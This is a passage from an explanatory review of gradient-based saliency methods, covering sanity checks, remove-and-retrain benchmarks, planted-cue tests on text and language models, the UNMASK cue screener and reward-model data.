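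Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM fail. In one example, the guided backpropagation maps from a network trained to estimate children's ages from hand radiographs were virtually indistinguishable from those of a network with completely random weights. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work that found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Grad-CAM passed less clearly than they conclude, because its SSIM scores on the photographs stayed close to those of the two methods that failed.

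### How the comparison affects the result

The mixed result for integrated gradients depends on how the maps are compared. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded to a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which compared only the absolute values of the scores. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of them a score of zero, whatever the weights. Two maps with the same zeros have similar rankings by absolute value even if the rest of their scores are unrelated. If the same 80% of scores are zero in both maps and the others are random positive numbers, the Spearman correlation is about 0.98.

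When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained model's saliency map and the randomised model's map fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the last layer. It stayed there because integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values, which are the same for both maps. Multiplying one digit's pixels by two sets of random numbers gave two maps with almost the same correlation, 0.424. When they kept the signs of the saliency values and included all the pixels, the correlation fell to zero.

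Integrated gradients depends on the weights, but a reader could easily miss this dependence in a map of absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly don't claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy. The later paper includes signed correlations, so it reports that the signs changed while the pictures still looked alike. The black pixels are not a problem for the plain gradient, which can be large there.

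### How the task affects the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticize the tests for using images with one main object. A handwritten digit, for example, is the only thing in its image, so a correct map should highlight it for a trained network and may also highlight it for a random one. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were perfectly faithful.

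They therefore designed tasks in which training should change the map. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both networks classified 99% of test images correctly. The maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both sets differed from the maps of a random network. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the relevant photograph, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both.

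Guided backpropagation passed these tests as well as the plain gradient did. The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to training. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also concludes that failing the weight test on one task doesn't show that a method is insensitive to weights in general. Yona and Greenfeld add that passing may mean little if methods as different as these two both pass.

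### Noise and unchanged layers

The speckle in plain-gradient maps resembles noise, which may explain the method's good result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that SSIM is close to zero for any two unrelated patterns of noise. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get almost the best possible score without using the network at all. Plain-gradient maps may likewise change a great deal for reasons unconnected with what the network has learned.

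Randomising weights starting from the last layer also leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Suppose a later unit receives input from ten strong units and ten weak ones, and each strong unit is at least ten times as active as any weak one. When random weights make the strong units' total contribution positive, the weak units' total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

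Binder and colleagues also tested the methods by blurring the 30 squares with the highest average scores in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recording how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified influential squares much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This reverses the ranking from the weight test. Averaging over squares may put speckled maps at a disadvantage, and the researchers acknowledge that the altered photographs are partly unnatural. They recommend using the weight test only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods that pass.

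*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised tests. One randomises the layers from first to last and reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the results. Scores for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad fell the most under this test, because their averaged maps changed less. On one network, the largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34. But SmoothGrad also averages the maps of noisy copies, so the revised test no longer evaluates the plain gradient as people normally use it.

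The other test avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins:

ξ = −Σ_b p_b log p_b

Here p_b is the share of scores in bin b. The test measures the relative rise in ξ after randomising every layer. A random network's output is less certain, so its map should also be less orderly. For example, if the shares in four bins change from 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% to 25% each, the entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39, or by 47%.

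This second test ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, again contradicting the 2018 paper. No method was consistently best, but all of them changed to some degree and so passed the yes-or-no version. The tests are also imperfect. Hedström and colleagues scored their reliability by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On this scale, where 1 is ideal, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in different settings, and no version scored above 0.74.

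Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the weights of a new model layer by layer and treats the low similarity between the maps before and after as a sign that the original maps show what the model responds to. If Binder and colleagues are right, the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

### Remove and retrain

A different kind of test asks whether the highlighted pixels contain information that a network needs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call theirs ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

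1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time.

The more accuracy falls after retraining, the more information the removed pixels contained. Retraining takes the most computation, but the result is hard to interpret without it. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore happened because the images looked unfamiliar, not because information was missing.

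The table gives the accuracy in per cent after removing 90% of the pixels. Lower accuracy means the method found more informative pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are both applied to the plain gradient here.

| Pixels chosen by | ImageNet | Food | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random choice | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
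| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random choice. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, and left accuracy on the food photographs at 83.1%. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in half of the copies and −3 in the other half, its score is 0 under SmoothGrad and 9 under the other two methods.

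The table ranks pixels by their signed gradients, which makes the plain gradient look worse than it is. Pixels with large negative gradients were removed last, although the network is as sensitive to them as to pixels with large positive ones. Squaring the gradients ranks pixels in the same order as taking their absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did for their original maps. With that ranking, the plain gradient did slightly better than random choice, which is still a poor result and in line with the retraining comparison by Shah and colleagues.

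### What retraining changes

ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the map may be wrong, or other pixels may contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last of the redundant features is removed.

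When a dataset is biased, removing the pixels a network relies on may not lower the accuracy of a retrained network. Suppose a network identifies the hospital only from its metal token, and the saliency maps correctly highlight the token. After the token is removed, a new network could identify the hospital from its style of image processing, which affects the whole picture. Accuracy would hardly change, so the maps would score poorly on ROAR despite being correct. An auditor needs to know which pixels a particular network uses, but ROAR measures which pixels contain information that some network could use.

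ROAR also favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10 and found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. Blurring that method's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related benchmark called ROAD. This is probably because neighbouring pixels have similar colours, so the retrained network can infer the colours of scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but can't do this for a whole missing patch. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so the same effect may explain part of these methods' large advantage.

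Tests without retraining have the opposite problem. In the brain scans that Sridhar and colleagues masked, a fall in the tumour score could be due to the general push towards "healthy" rather than the importance of the masked pixels.

### Unstable and conflicting maps

A saliency map can also change when the image hardly does, as Smilkov and colleagues found. In the earlier example, z = 2x₁ + 0.05 sin(100x₂), the derivative for the tag is 5 at x₂ = 0 and about −5 at x₂ = 0.031, although the logit is practically the same. Both derivatives are correct, so the instability comes from the model, not the method. A stable map is not necessarily more faithful. For example, an edge detector's output is stable under small changes to a network's weights because it doesn't use them.

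Retraining the same design from a new random start can also change the scores, as it did in the graph-network audit. Both maps may again be right, because separately trained copies can respond differently to the same change in input, as the copies of the DNA network did. Someone studying one deployed model needs that model's map, but a pattern has to recur across several copies to support a claim about the dataset.

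Schwenke and Atzmueller note that different methods can also give completely different scores for a single model, which raises the question of what the scores mean. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the plain gradient measures sensitivity and integrated gradients measures contribution. Agreement between methods can also be uninformative. Gradient times input and integrated gradients had the same similarity scores in several of the 2018 tests, but their formulas are so closely related that one result does little to confirm the other.

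Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately alter saliency maps so that they mislead.

### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether a saliency map depends on the class it is supposed to explain. They drew one map for a network's most probable class and another for its second most probable, then compared the brightest 5% of pixels in each. Two random maps would share about 5% of these pixels. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. Most of the five methods they tested, all Grad-CAM or its relatives, failed on photographs across four network designs.

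Their own method removes what the target class has in common with the classes that the network often confuses with it. If g is the gradient for the target class and h is the average gradient for the other classes, both taken at an inner layer, it uses

g′ = g − (g·h / h·h) h

For example, if g = (3, 1) and h = (1, 1), then g′ = (1, −1). The method had lower overlap than competing methods, and covering the pixels it highlighted usually reduced the network's confidence about as much as covering the pixels they highlighted.

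But high overlap isn't always a fault. If the logits for "abnormal" and "normal" are z/2 and −z/2, their gradients in the bone-and-tag example are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Maps of absolute values are then identical for the two classes, and both are correct.

Many newer comparisons concern vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate attention weights that set how much each patch draws on the others. These weights can also be used to make a saliency map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, describes methods that combine attention weights with gradients to get a separate map for each class. *DAVE* (2026) introduces a method for vision transformers and compares it with six others, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One of its measures is the share of a map's scores that falls inside a box around the object.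 Another tracks the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed, lowest score first. The better the ranking, the longer that probability should stay high. A high score on the box measure is not evidence that a method can find dataset bias, because many spurious features lie outside the box.

Neither *CASE* nor *DAVE* includes the plain gradient in its comparison. It was included in the 2024 tests, where it depended on the weights but ranked below guided backpropagation in the entropy test. Its main advantage is now speed. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes maps based on gradients and activations as useful for rapid inspection and debugging, because they take only a few backward passes.

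## Do saliency vectors work for text and language models?

Saliency vectors can't be computed directly from words because words, unlike pixel brightness, can't change by small amounts. A text model, however, splits the text into words or parts of words, called tokens, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Software can differentiate the model's output with respect to these numbers. In the standard version of BERT, a widely used text model, this gives 768 derivatives per token.

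Readers want one score per word, so the software has to reduce these derivatives to a single number. If e is a word's embedding and g is the gradient with respect to it, two common choices are the length of the gradient and its product with the embedding:

‖g‖ = √(Σ_j g_j²)

g·e = Σ_j g_j e_j

The two can rank words differently. Suppose a film-review classifier uses two-component embeddings, and a review contains an actor's name and the adjective "moving".

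| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Length | Product | Mean derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman | (4, 3) | (3, −4) | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| moving | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 3 | 1 |

The length ranks "Freeman" first, while the product gives it a score of zero. The product estimates how much the logit would fall if the word's embedding shrank to zero, and for "Freeman" the effects of the two components cancel. But replacing "Freeman" with a name whose embedding is (3, 4) would change the logit by an estimated (3, −4)·(−1, 1) = −7. The length shows that the classifier is sensitive to the name, but not whether the name makes a positive prediction more or less likely.

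### Invented words as planted cues

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested these reductions by planting invented words in three datasets: short film-review sentences, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of cue:

- **Single word:** one invented word means one label, and another means the other label.
- **Word in context:** those words determine the label only if a further invented word is also present.
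- **Ordered pair:** two invented words both appear, and their order determines the label.

Adding the texts with cues made each dataset 20% larger. For the two harder cues, the researchers also put single cue words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one cue word alone did not reveal the label. To check that the models relied on the cues, they tested them on texts whose labels depended only on the cue. Every model trained with cues scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%.

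The main measure was precision. If a cue has k words, precision is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the cue, so for a single-word cue it is how often the cue ranks first. The next table shows the published precision averaged over the three datasets. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence, while BERT is a transformer. The baseline for integrated gradients was all zeros for the LSTM and, for BERT, the placeholder that BERT uses for a hidden word.

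| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times embedding | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

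The length of the gradient was almost perfect for BERT but mediocre for the LSTM, while the product of the gradient and the embedding worked much better on the LSTM than on BERT. A method that worked on a simple cue could still do poorly on a harder one. On full film reviews, the product found all the single-word cues in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the cue depended on context.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because some of its connections skip layers. BERT's design may also explain the product's failure. Before its first layer, BERT adds position information to each embedding and rescales the result to a standard size. Stretching or shrinking the embedding therefore barely changes the output, and the product measures only that change.

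The mean did badly on both models because positive and negative derivatives cancel. An earlier study had found single-word cues in BERT only 12% to 13% of the time, and Bastings and colleagues attribute this to the study's use of the mean. A report that "gradients" failed on text is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which reduction was used.

These are among the best results for the plain gradient, but the conditions were favourable. The cue words appeared nowhere else in the data and completely determined the label. All the models compared relied on the cue, so the precision figures cannot show whether an odd word would also rank highly in a model that ignored it. In the image experiments, tags ranked highly even in models that ignored them.

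### Actors' names and identity words

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a more realistic cue. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The model relied strongly on the names even when they were inserted into only 0.3% of the training reviews. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers replaced the original actor's name with the one linked to negative reviews.

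Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could separate the planted name from random names. Integrated gradients did worse than both LIME and a new method that traces the label back through the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The new method needs one forward pass and no gradients, while LIME used 3,000 forward passes. They did not test the length of the plain gradient, which had done best on BERT.

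Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied biases in hate-speech classifiers that nobody had planted. They took comments that mention race, gender or religion and replaced the identity words, for example changing "black" to "white". The resulting change in the predicted probability measures how much the classifier relies on the identity. They then checked whether this change was larger for comments whose identity words had high attribution scores.

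The length of the gradient was among the best methods, and the mean was again much worse. For Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, the researchers ranked 4,000 predictions by the length of the gradient on the identity words. Swapping identities changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. Asking a language model to judge whether each prediction was biased worked less well, even with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The predictions it flagged had an average change of 4.42 points, and those it did not flag had an average change of 2.35.

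The gradient was much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Swapping identity words in a validation set and measuring the changes directly gave a better ranking, usually with less computation. Wang and colleagues needed a list of identity words to interpret the gradients, and an auditor with that list could make the swaps instead. Penalising attribution scores on those words during training reduced several measures of bias with little loss of accuracy, provided the researchers chose the penalty's strength based on both fairness and accuracy.

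### When the model writes its answer

A language model that writes text has no single class score to differentiate. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, differentiate the logit of each new token in turn. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead differentiate the log-probability of a whole passage Y given a prompt X:

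log p(Y | X) = Σ_t log p(y_t | X, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here y_t is the t-th token the model generates. One backward pass gives the gradient of the whole sum, but this gradient does not show which part of the answer a word in the prompt affected. Separate gradients for each answer token would show this, but they would require one backward pass per token. For a 500-token answer to a 2,000-token prompt, this would produce a million scores for the prompt alone.

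A million scores are too many for a person to read, so researchers group them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also scores how each new token depends on the tokens the model wrote before it, links these scores into a graph, and averages them by sentence. On questions that require several steps or facts, the graph improved faithfulness scores by an average of 11% over treating each written token separately.

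The choice of output matters for text as it does for images. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) take the gradient of the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of a specific alternative, such as "true" minus "false", so that anything raising both equally cancels out.

Computing a gradient still takes fewer passes through the model than removing parts of the input one at a time. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives the example of 2,000 tokens of reasoning about an image divided into 50 regions. Removing each region in turn takes 50 forward passes, while a gradient summed over all the tokens takes one forward and one backward pass. But a backward pass through a large model needs a lot of memory, and Ye and colleagues cite limited computing power as a reason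 for leaving out models such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Saliency vectors are also harder to interpret for models that reason before answering. Wang and colleagues excluded these models because attribution methods traced the final prediction mainly to the model's own reasoning, not to the comment it was evaluating. If an identity word influenced the first line of that reasoning, a gradient for the answer could highlight the reasoning and give the word a low score.

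### Tests on large language models

Ye and colleagues designed prompts in which one example should matter most. A prompt might show "aa" becoming "aaaa", which fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". Only one other example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", rules out doubling. An attribution method should rank that example among the top two, since the model needs it and at least one other to work out the rule.

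Across six open models, the length of the plain gradient usually worked better than integrated gradients or the gradient multiplied by the embedding. Integrated gradients did worst of the three, perhaps because the points between an all-zero baseline and the real prompt no longer represent the same task. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models but worked well on prompts with up to 100 examples. On some tasks, none of the methods worked.

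Removing examples one at a time generally worked best, but it also made mistakes. In some tasks, one model almost always followed the same default rule when the decisive example was missing, so removing that example hardly changed the answer if the default was right. This weakness affects many of the comparisons because removal tests are the usual standard for judging gradients.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring sentences or tokens from a text and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. The plain gradient did consistently worse than their own method, which learns how much weight to give each attention head. Learning these weights takes the equivalent of about 64,000 forward passes, but afterwards each attribution takes less than half as long as a forward pass and about an eighth as long as a backward pass.

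Huang and Chan found that some earlier tests had favoured methods that gave high average scores, because those methods kept more of the text. They therefore made every method keep the same expected share of words. On Llama and Mistral models, the plain gradient beat random scores at identifying words that preserve the output, with averages of 0.500 against 0.427 on one model and 0.467 against 0.365 on the other. When the test removed the high-scoring words instead, the gradient beat random scores on only one of the two models. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words, so a short list of top words is hard to trust.

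In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models and four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and compared them with 50 random selections of the same size. When they deleted the remaining tokens, the top-ranked tokens preserved the prediction less well than random ones in 18 of 56 settings. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often ranked words such as "a" at the top and ignored words such as "gorgeous".

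Measured faithfulness could also depend on how the researchers removed words. For one model and task, attention scores beat 86.4% of random selections when the other words were deleted, but only 42.6% when words from other texts replaced them. Basu and Chakraborty also found no correlation between faithfulness and agreement with the words people had marked as important, so a sensible-looking highlight is no better evidence of faithfulness in text than in an image.

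The weak results are compatible with the near-perfect ones for BERT. Bastings and colleagues looked for invented words that decided the label by themselves, while these tests used ordinary text, where the evidence is spread across many words. The gradient's length also measures how sensitive the output is to a word, whereas removing the word measures how much it contributes to the current output.

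### Screening for surface cues with UNMASK

Some biases in text do not correspond to particular words that a saliency map could highlight. In natural language inference, a classifier takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Classifiers often predict "follows" when the sentences share many words. A saliency map might highlight the shared words, but it would not show that the classifier relied on the amount of overlap.

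*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for such patterns without gradients. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface cues, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The software then tests whether each cue is associated with a label and repeats the test on separate data. It measures the association with an odds ratio, which is 2.86 for the word "never" and the label "contradicts". If a third of the pairs without "never" were contradictions, that ratio would mean 59% of the pairs with "never" were contradictions.

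To test whether the classifier relies on a cue, UNMASK has a language model rewrite texts so that the cue disappears but the correct label stays the same. "He never left the house" could become "He stayed in the house". The program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the probability of the associated label falls significantly across many such pairs, UNMASK counts the classifier as relying on the cue.

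On MNLI, a standard inference dataset, the statistical tests selected ten cues. Tests with rewritten texts confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and that RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, relied on six. One cue had an odds ratio of 10.01, but the tests did not show that either model relied on it.

On film reviews, UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 cues it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as a successful check, because words such as "good" are legitimate evidence of sentiment. The design partly explains the result, since each rewritten review had to express the same sentiment in other words.

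UNMASK can also supply groups for rebalancing. On a dataset of online comments, it found ten cues for toxicity, six of which contained words for demographic groups. Retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that an earlier study achieved with groups labelled by hand. But with a different repair method, simple word statistics produced better groups than UNMASK.

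The method can find only cues that fit in a short program, which excludes most differences in topic or style. The rewriting may also change more than the intended cue, and it often removes several cues at once, so the measured effect can overstate each cue's importance.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so if it relies on a spurious cue, that cue can affect everything the language model writes. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a collection of better and worse answers used to evaluate reward models. They found cues in length and formatting, and among the safety questions, an apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161. They did not test a reward model, so these patterns in the data are not evidence that reward models rely on the cues.

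*Grad2Reward* (2026) uses gradients from a language-model judge to divide the reward for an answer among its tokens. It scores each token by multiplying the gradient of the judge's decision by the token's embedding. If the judge favoured a stock phrase, this method might reward the phrase directly. The scores could also help an auditor look for such phrases, but that use would need its own test with planted cues.

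### Access to the weights

Backpropagation requires the model's weights and the values inside its layers. Huang and Chan acknowledge that this restricts their gradient method to open models such as Llama and Mistral. For a closed model, only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can compute a saliency vector.

An outsider could estimate a derivative for a closed image classifier by changing one pixel slightly and comparing the scores. Language-model services normally accept text, not embeddings, so outsiders cannot make an equally small change to a word. They can still delete or replace words and compare the answers. UNMASK's test for reliance needs only the model's output probabilities.

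A saliency vector from an open model can suggest which cues to test in another model, but it can't show that the other model relies on them. BERT and RoBERTa, for example, learned different cues from the same training data. Even with open weights, an auditor can't establish dataset bias without counting how often the cue and the label occur together, which is impossible if the developer keeps the training data private.
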